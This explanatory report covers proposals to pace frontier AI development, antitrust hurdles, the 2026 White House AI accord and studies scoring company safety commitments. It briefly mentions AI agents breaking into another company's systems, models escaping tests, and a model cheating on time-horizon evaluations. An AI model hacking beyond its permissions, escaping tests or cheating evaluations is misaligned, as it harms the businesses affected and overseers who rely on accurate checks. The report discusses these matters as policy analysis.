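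Anthropic has since tried slowing down on a small scale. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay has a clear start and length, but Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress by January to resume.

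Each company would lose less from a joint delay than from delaying alone, but a joint delay could be illegal. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may be restraining trade under the Sherman Act, even if they mean well. In 1969 the American government sued the country's four largest car makers, alleging that they had conspired to delay devices for reducing smog. The companies settled and agreed not to restrain the development of such devices. The comparison is uncomfortable for AI companies because competitors that agree to delay a technology may be protecting the public or themselves, and the agreement can look the same in both cases.

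The Supreme Court has also been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who undercut each other would do dangerous work. The court ruled that the law does not allow a defence based on the assumption that "competition itself is unreasonable". AI companies that agreed to postpone their next models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

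Companies that share methods for testing models run much less legal risk than companies that agree not to release one before a set date. Amodei wrote only that "some forms" of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but a customer or competitor could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption, or impose the limit itself so that companies would not need an agreement. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wanted companies to begin setting voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

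An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), was more specific about what the companies would agree to. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had taken adequate precautions and met certain safety thresholds. Amodei's second step has no trigger like the failed test. Alaga and Schuett set out versions ranging from public pressure on individual companies to a legal duty to pause, and they too saw competition law as a serious obstacle.

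### Measuring a speed limit

If companies did get permission to limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress", they would need to measure that rate, and there is no agreed way to do so.

Fist and colleagues write that AI capabilities are doubling every 7 months in software development and every 5 months in cybersecurity. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 in software, and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 in cybersecurity.

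Suppose a law allowed capabilities to grow no more than fourfold in a year. The same models would be within the limit on one measure and well over it on the other. Somebody would have to decide which measure counts, or how to average them, and each company would presumably favour the measure that showed its capabilities growing most slowly.

Even a single measure can be unreliable. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from about 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. That 24-fold gap is about four and a half doublings, or two and a half years of progress at one doubling every 7 months. A regulator could hardly fine a company for exceeding a limit when the measurement depends this much on the scoring rule.

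A limit on training compute would be easier to apply, but developers can make models more capable without using more of it.

In Part 2 Amodei largely avoids the problem by proposing a waiting period. Congress would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to build its successors, so that people had time to study it, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a shorter wait on itself. When a new model advances the frontier, the company doesn't use it for research on future models for 14 days, except in safety work.

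Days are much easier to count than capabilities. A waiting period would also have most effect when AI research is moving fastest. If a company always needs its newest model to build the next one, the number of models it can build in a year is

365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting).

The building times below are invented.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
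|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would limit any company to about four generations of models a year, however quickly its AI worked. At today's slower pace, it would cut a company's output of new models by roughly a third, while Anthropic's 14-day rule would reduce it very little.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, since researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much better each model may be than the last, so a company could build fewer models and make each one a larger improvement. Somebody would also have to define research, because a tool that makes training more reliable might count as safety work or as a way to build stronger models faster. Companies would have a strong incentive to call it safety work.

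Only people inside a company can see whether it is using a new model to help build the next one, so this is something definite for embedded evaluators to check. If two evaluators could read the records of which models ran on which projects, they would probably agree on whether the company had waited before using the new model this way.

The other elements of Part 2 are less exact. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent testing with a government power to block, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. The thresholds would slow companies the most, and they are the hardest to write because somebody has to decide how much safety is enough.

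Zvi supports most of the list but asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company could easily satisfy the letter of such a rule if it wanted to. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its real decisions.

Amodei calls Part 2 an "early outline". Its penalties and its power to block depend on Congress, and President Trump opposes binding rules. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. An AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but 67 would be very hard to get without weakening the rules.

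### Missiles, nuclear tests and China

Arms control negotiators have often chosen to limit what they could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could photograph. They did not limit the number of warheads per missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to a single missile.

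The 1963 test ban followed the same logic. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could expect to detect the others' tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because their instruments could not always distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the three countries moved their tests underground and continued them for decades.

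Data centres, like missile silos, are large enough for satellites to see, and they use a great deal of electricity. But the same chips can be used to train a stronger model, answer customers' questions or run safety experiments, and it is hard to tell which from outside. A limit on the growth of capabilities is therefore difficult to verify remotely, as a ban on underground nuclear tests is, and a government would want inspectors on the other side's premises before trusting it. METR can do some of this inspection within the United States, but it is hard to imagine Chinese laboratories giving an American organisation the same access, or American laboratories admitting evaluators chosen in Beijing.

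Negotiators could copy the 1963 nuclear test ban and limit only what they can observe, perhaps the number of advanced chips in the largest data centres. Companies would then have a strong reason to get more out of each chip, so capabilities could keep rising under the limit, just as nuclear testing continued underground.

Timing is another problem. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two" for alignment research without giving up the American lead. In November he estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, a delay of a year or two could eliminate that lead. Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety, so he is asking the Chinese government to join a slowdown designed to keep China behind.

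Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-owned Global Times, which wrote that the plan's aim was to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Trump also rejected the plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline requires much less trust than a limit on the speed of AI development, because neither side has to inspect the other or give anything up.

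### What the critics say

Some critics understandably do not know what "pacing" means, because its supporters use the word for different things. Amodei wants capabilities to improve more slowly. Fist and colleagues want companies to shift effort between kinds of research. A commentator in Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) thinks research should continue at full speed and only releases should wait, as with new drugs. Under that definition, a company could "pace" for years while building ever stronger systems in-house, which is what the July signers feared. The waiting period in Part 2 answers much of the critics' complaint because it bars companies from one specified act for a set period.

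Others find even the clearer version too weak. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi asks what would change Amodei's mind, and whether he would support a pause that included every country. Unless Amodei says what would change his mind, people outside Anthropic can't tell when its promise to stop would take effect.

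A third group suspects that the leading companies are protecting themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei had accepted much of this by November, when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to outside regulation. He thinks large companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has given no thought to controlling the officials who could switch an AI system off.

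The suspicion that these plans favour the leading companies is reasonable, but it fits some parts better than others. A general slowdown would help whoever is ahead when it starts. An agreement among the leaders would be worse, because they could choose terms that suited them, which competition law exists partly to prevent. But the June framework exempts small developers, and Anthropic's waiting rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress adopted the wording of Anthropic's rule, a company catching up could use its new models immediately while the leader waited.

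## What did the White House accord of September 2026 commit its signers to?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the executives as OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The signers agreed that each company should have four "layers of controls and audits" for its most advanced models and that the companies would meet regularly to work out standards. Amodei had published his plan for pacing seventeen days earlier, but the accord doesn't commit any company to slowing down or holding back a model.

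The accord does not cover the whole American AI industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which also trains its own models, came to the White House meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of AMD and Palantir did not sign either.

### The accord clause by clause

| Clause | What each company should do | What the signers left open |
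|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking | What "robust" means, which results are alarming, and what happens to a model that produces them |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether the team is independent of the engineers it checks, and how quickly they must fix a problem |
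| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess the controls | What "independent" means, who pays, and what the auditor may see and publish |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | How often the committee meets, and whether anyone else sees the reports |
| Meetings on standards | Meet the other companies to establish standards and best practices | How often they meet, when the standards are due, and whether anyone must follow them |

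No clause in the accord sets a date or a penalty. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the signers did not assign any federal agency to supervise the companies. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Unlike the accord's safety controls, the renaming had a deadline. Business Standard reports that the order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term.

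The clauses apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", which the signers did not define. The missing definition makes little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, could argue that none of the models it trains is at the frontier. A compute threshold like California's would have settled whether any of them is.

The accord's only promise about results is in the clause on internal controls, which says the controls should ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording is fairly easy to apply. If a company's agents broke into another business, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, two outsiders would probably agree that the controls had failed. But they would have to hear about the incident first, and the signers did not promise to report any. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is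 Absurd'* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

The internal team and the outside auditor have to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's only control against the misuse of biology is an employee who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a week. If the employee had read all 100, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended, even if the model had taken part in millions of conversations. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more generally in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

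The National Law Review finds the outside audit the most interesting part of the accord. Banks, hospitals and listed companies already rely on independent testing, because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. If a regulator tried to list every technical safeguard, the list could also go out of date quickly, which is less of a problem for an auditor.

The accord has an auditor and a committee, but it lacks the kind of rules that US law added for both after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee on its board, and it still hid large debts. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which defined independence for directors on audit committees, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies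 they audit, and created a body to inspect the auditors. Without such rules, Anthropic could count Accenture as its independent evaluator even though the two companies run a joint business group.

The signers wanted to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditors' reports go to the board, so the public might not learn what the auditors found.

### "Should", "will" and "committed"

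Connor Martin, the former foreign-investment official, bases much of his Council on Foreign Relations critique of the accord on its verbs. The signers introduced the four layers with "we believe each company should implement", so an executive could sign the accord, never hire an auditor and still sincerely believe that companies should have one.

Martin finds the word "will" only near the end of the accord, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly". This was probably the easiest promise to make because, as he notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already holding talks on safety. It may still have had some practical value, since competition law makes such talks risky and Martin thinks one could plausibly read Trump's signature as a signal that federal enforcers would tolerate them. He adds that it is unclear whether Trump meant to endorse Amodei's request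 for help with competition law.

His count may omit a sentence that Republic World paraphrases, in which the four layers "will give" companies, customers and the public confidence in the technology. That sentence is a prediction, however, so it does not affect his argument.

The closing sentence is harder to reconcile with Martin's description of the accord as "conspicuously noncommittal". The signers wrote that they believe the controls and audits are critical, whether or not anyone requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The word "believe" does not qualify the commitment, and "this" means implementing the controls and audits. If Meta never hired an outside auditor, a critic could quote the sentence against it.

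The signers have since treated the accord as a commitment. Zuckerberg posted that the leaders of every major American laboratory "have committed to implementing" controls, audits and reviews, according to The Western Journal. In December the White House spoke of board committees reviewing each company's "compliance with the Accord", which implies that the accord contains terms to comply with.

Martin is right that the accord does not compel anybody, but the companies did make a commitment. It is weak mainly because it has no date and uses vague words such as "robust". A company with no auditor in 2028 could say it was still committed to hiring one. Adding "by 31 December 2026" to the last sentence would have ruled out that answer without making the accord any more legally binding.

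The accord's mixture of verbs also confused reporters. Business Standard wrote that the framework "asks" companies to strengthen their checks, while Republic World wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers.

A public commitment can also have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American law against deceptive business practices, has acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises. An AI company that falsely told customers it had an outside auditor would risk similar action. The commission would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

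### Is the accord a significant step?

When reporters asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding." A moral duty depends a good deal on the people who accepted it. Huang signed for Nvidia and resigned within two months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia forms export-control panel as Huang affair puts China ties in focus*. The accord's closing sentence refers to companies rather than individuals, so Nvidia is still committed, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, never signed the accord.

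Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord can work, but only if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

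Martin explains why goodwill may not be enough. A company has a business reason to move money from capability to safety only if an extra dollar brings in at least as much from safety work as it would from making models more capable. He cites reported figures from Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which show an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, with revenue up more than 1,000 per cent in a year. A company losing money and growing this fast has a strong incentive to keep improving what its customers pay for. The accord does not make safety work more profitable or neglect more expensive.

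Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". According to Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), he also described it as "a start" and as something the whole industry could accept. The signers disagree about how dangerous AI is and probably could not have agreed on a text about the danger, but they did agree that outsiders should check their controls. The accord partly resembles the agreements that Sunstein recommends, in which people support the same specific measure for different reasons, but the measure in the accord is not specific.

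Londono (2026) defends the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Defenders can also point out that the accord goes beyond the voluntary commitments the Biden administration secured in 2023, which provided for outside testing but not for oversight by a board committee. Martin finds the new text less detailed than the old one. Both judgements can be right, because the signers covered more of a company's organisation but explained less about what the company should do.

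Another defence is that people can already sue a company whose negligence harms them, so AI companies have a reason to be careful without any new rule. The accord might even help the people suing, because American courts often consider what an industry regards as proper care when they decide whether a company was negligent, and six leading companies have now put in writing that these controls and audits are critical. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victims would have to show that better controls would have prevented it. No company could afford the damages from the worst accidents that AI researchers worry about.

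The signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they did not ask Congress to do so.

### The dates that the companies agreed in December

On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and the White House announced dates for some of the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports most of the dates. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement on technical controls.

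| Date | What the companies will do | White House wording | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Companies "agreed" | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | Companies "agreed" | Yes, because the announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for their controls | Companies "committed" | Only if the company publishes them |
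| 31 January 2027 | Have a board committee meet to review compliance | Companies "will aim" | Only if the company discloses the meeting |

These dates are a real improvement on the accord as signed in September. A company that has hired no auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a date it agreed to, and can no longer reply that it is still committed to hiring one. The dates came about nine weeks after the accord, perhaps because officials had taken on the job of following up.

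The accord still leaves the companies considerable discretion. In December they must announce a timeline for the technical controls, but they choose the dates in it, so a company could comply by promising controls for 2030. Until then, its new auditor might have little to audit. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The standards and the committee meeting have the same deadline, so a committee could meet in early January to review compliance before the company had any standards. Each company also only "aims" to hold the meeting, so it would keep its promise even if it tried and failed.

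The December wording on hacking is also slightly different. In September the controls were to stop models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, and in December "unintended" became "unexpected". A company that knew its model often broke out of tests could therefore argue that the new wording didn't cover another escape, because the company had expected it.

CNA mentions no penalty for missing a deadline, but officials will soon have an occasion to report on the results. Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This is presumably the task force that met the companies. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

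Some of the companies had already done part of the work by early December, though not always because of the accord.

- Anthropic had Accenture and METR as outside evaluators, but both arrangements followed from Amodei's earlier promise to admit embedded evaluators.
- OpenAI had agreements with four outside organisations and linked them to the accord. Apollo Research's task there comes close to the clause on outside auditors, because it includes checking OpenAI's own ability to detect problems.
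- Nvidia created a board committee in November, with three named directors and a plan to meet at least quarterly. Two of the company's internal teams report to it. This is much the structure that the accord describes, but The Standard reports that the committee oversees national security and export controls. Its stated remit does not include the safety of Nvidia's models.
- For Google, Meta and xAI, CNA names no auditor, board committee or published standard. It also does not report which of the six companies had already met any of the dates, or whether they had held the regular meetings on standards that they promised in September.

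## How have proposals and commitments been scored, and what did the scores show?

Researchers have measured how well AI companies kept an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. Others have scored company safety frameworks, laws and policy proposals. Most scorers split a text into items and decide what would satisfy each one. They then collect evidence, usually from published documents, and two or more people rate it and settle their disagreements. Scorers make choices at each step, which is partly why OpenAI scored 83 per cent in one study in 2025 and 33 per cent in another.

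### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and make AI-generated images and audio recognisable.

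Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They could not tell from the original wording whether a company had done enough, so they turned each of 30 short verbatim passages from the commitments into a yes-or-no question. They counted as evidence only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and model documentation, not journalism or leaks. A "yes" meant that they had found published proof, so a "no" could mean either that the company had not done what it promised or that it had done it without publishing anything about it.

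Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and gave a source and a quotation for their answers. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it settled on an answer. Two people who had read nothing would also have agreed fairly often. If each had answered "yes" 53 per cent of the time, which is the share in the final scores, luck alone would have produced agreement on about half of the questions:

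0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50.

The researchers therefore got about half of the way from luck to complete agreement:

(0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51.

Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the initial disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies publish. Their exercise comes close to a real trial of the two-outsiders test, since two people who understood the subject looked for evidence about the same promises and disagreed on a quarter of the answers. Some of the disagreement probably arose because Wang and colleagues were still refining their criteria as they went, but they needed their own criteria only because the commitments didn't contain any.

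### Does a company "empower" its safety team?

One of the 30 questions shows how much the scorers had to decide for themselves. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. A company could empower such a team by hiring more people, letting it block a launch, or having its head report to the chief executive.

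Wang and colleagues passed a company only if it publicly identified the team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Adobe had written about an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but it failed because the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power. Amazon also failed, because it had described training its employees in subjects such as fairness and privacy rather than a team with resources or authority. Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of the process before a launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

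Only those two companies passed. Adobe would probably have passed too if the researchers had asked only whether a team existed, and perhaps no company would have passed if they had required a documented veto over launches. The wording allows all three readings, so the result of 2 out of 16 depends partly on the rubric. The scorers would have needed almost no judgement to assess a promise that the head of trust and safety may delay any launch by 30 days.

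Where the wording was especially loose, Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some sexual exploitation of children.

### What the 16 companies scored

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, and Apple came last with 4, or 13.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent.

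| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find weaknesses | 3 | 35% |
| Help to solve society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
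| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The high score for marking content is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight that make them, the average was 84 per cent, still higher than for any other commitment.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Wang and colleagues report two different average scores for protecting them, 17 per cent and 23 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets 0 per cent in their text and 100 per cent in their figures. This commitment has only three questions, and one company's result moves the average by six points. The low scores may make security look worse than it is, since companies have reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves.

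All 16 companies passed the question about reporting what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models, but none passed the question about helping citizens understand the technology.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that followed in September scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. If so, a company could score well without changing anything because of its promise. They recommend that future commitments fit the kind of company that signs, and that each state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that signers publish a report after six months on what they have done about each commitment. The 2026 accord does not require signers to report publicly.

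### Grading company safety frameworks

All the signers in 2023 made essentially the same promises, so scorers could use one list of questions for all of them. But each company writes its own safety framework, and a company that promises very little can keep all its promises. A scorer therefore has to decide what a good framework would contain.

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed an early set of criteria. Graders would judge whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check either. They divided these questions into seven criteria and 21 indicators, with six grades from A to F. They did not grade any real framework, and the grades in their sample table are illustrations.

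Alaga and colleagues also described three ways to use the rubric. Outside researchers could fill it in as a survey. Experts could grade a framework, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade it again (a Delphi study). An auditor could grade the framework with access to confidential information and key staff. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively. Two graders could easily read the same document and disagree about how likely a company is to comply with it.

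Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 much narrower criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, and took their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They applied the criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies, giving 780 scores of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything. They published more than 100,000 words of reasons for the scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can check the reasoning behind it.

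One criterion is whether a company defines how much risk it is willing to accept, for example in money for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on this, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues also marked companies down for writing "we may consider" instead of "we will". Connor Martin made a similar criticism of the verbs in the 2026 accord.

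Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational, which partly explains the low scores, and point out that other industries had decades to develop their practices.

They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted under each criterion. For example, if one company scored 75 per cent on governance and 10 on testing, and another scored 10 and 50, their averages would be 42.5 and 30, but a company that matched the higher score in each category would average 62.5. The 54 per cent figure is useful evidence against the claim that more specific commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already published each of the provisions behind it.

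Copying would help with some parts of a framework more than others. The combined score is 75 per cent for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39 per cent for analysing risks and setting thresholds, where even the best existing examples leave a lot out.

The same twelve companies' policies look much better when their provisions are counted rather than graded. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists provisions on accountability in all twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues gave the same companies a median score of 20 per cent for governance. A brief sentence about who is responsible may get a company onto METR's list, but it would earn perhaps 10 or 25 per cent in a graded study.

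Stelling and colleagues disclose one possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 per cent. Some of the results are out of date, since Anthropic in February 2026 replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Its fourth edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including how they assess risks, what harm their products already do, and how they protect whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and other organisations' tests. They also sent the companies 35 questions, which five of the nine answered.

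Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

Anthropic did best with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral did worst with 0.33, an F. None of the nine companies got better than a D+ on what the institute calls existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Many of the reviewers' complaints were that the frameworks lacked elements of a concrete proposal. Thresholds rarely had numbers. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting them to decisions about releasing a model, so crossing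 one need not have any effect.

Small differences in score between editions mean little. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In the following July's edition it scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the grade table shows a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, but the July edition gives OpenAI a C+ elsewhere. Seven of the eight companies scored in both editions lost points, and some lost far more than OpenAI, such as DeepSeek, which fell from 1.02 to 0.47. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, so some of these changes may come from the method.

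The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and it also campaigns on AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute's call for a ban. A company that thinks the statement is badly drafted could lose marks for not signing it. The effect is probably small, because these two indicators would make up a thirtieth of the overall score if all the indicators in that area counted equally.

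The Future of Life Institute also criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for being vague, noting that both have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development but have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The institute's own *Statement on Superintelligence* is open to a similar objection.

### Comparing proposals and laws

Scorers of company promises can look for evidence of what the company did, but when nobody has adopted a proposal, they can only study its text. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals by asking why each proposal's authors wanted to govern AI, what they wanted to govern, who would do it and how. They did not score the proposals or judge their merits.

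A proposal can be specific on one element and vague on another. Three civil society groups wanted the Federal Trade Commission to prevent "toxic competition via structural interventions". This names an agency, but the intervention could be anything from blocking a merger to breaking up a company. A proposal can also lose an element after publication. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave the job of aligning very advanced AI to its Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded.

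Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to act, because the five proposals they compared rarely discussed the order in which different measures should come. They had picked these five partly for their concrete recommendations, so the average proposal is unlikely to discuss the order more often. Because of this selection, their comparison also cannot show how common vague proposals are.

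They then looked for assumptions that must hold for the proposals to work. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University that published the comparison, reports that most of the proposals depend on people with the right skills and on AI processes and frameworks, but that they differ on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. A government could therefore start training or hiring specialists before choosing between the proposals.

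A more ambitious but informal exercise appeared on an online forum in 2026. One person rated 21 laws, company policies and declarations on how they dealt with 29 kinds of risk. The texts included the European Union's AI Act, Anthropic's framework and the Bletchley Declaration. For each risk, a text got 0 if it didn't deal with the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained some provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it also had a means of enforcement. Aspirational wording could earn 1 at most, so a text that only called for discussion could not score higher.

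The 609 ratings averaged 0.64, between the scores for silence and for a mention. Nearly nine in ten ratings were one of those two scores, and only about 2 per cent reached 3. The scorer concluded that the world has enough declarations and voluntary frameworks but lacks institutions that can monitor and punish.

The average is less alarming than it looks. A law that dealt perfectly with one of the 29 risks and ignored the rest would average only

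3 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.10.

Governments can pass several laws, so a narrow one is not a failure. A low average can also hide good coverage. If one text scored 3 for enforceable provisions on a risk and the other 20 did not mention it, the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14, although the risk would be well covered wherever that law applied. The highest score for each risk in each country would show gaps better than an average over all the texts. One person did all the scoring, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed, though the excerpts and reasoning are available for anyone to check.

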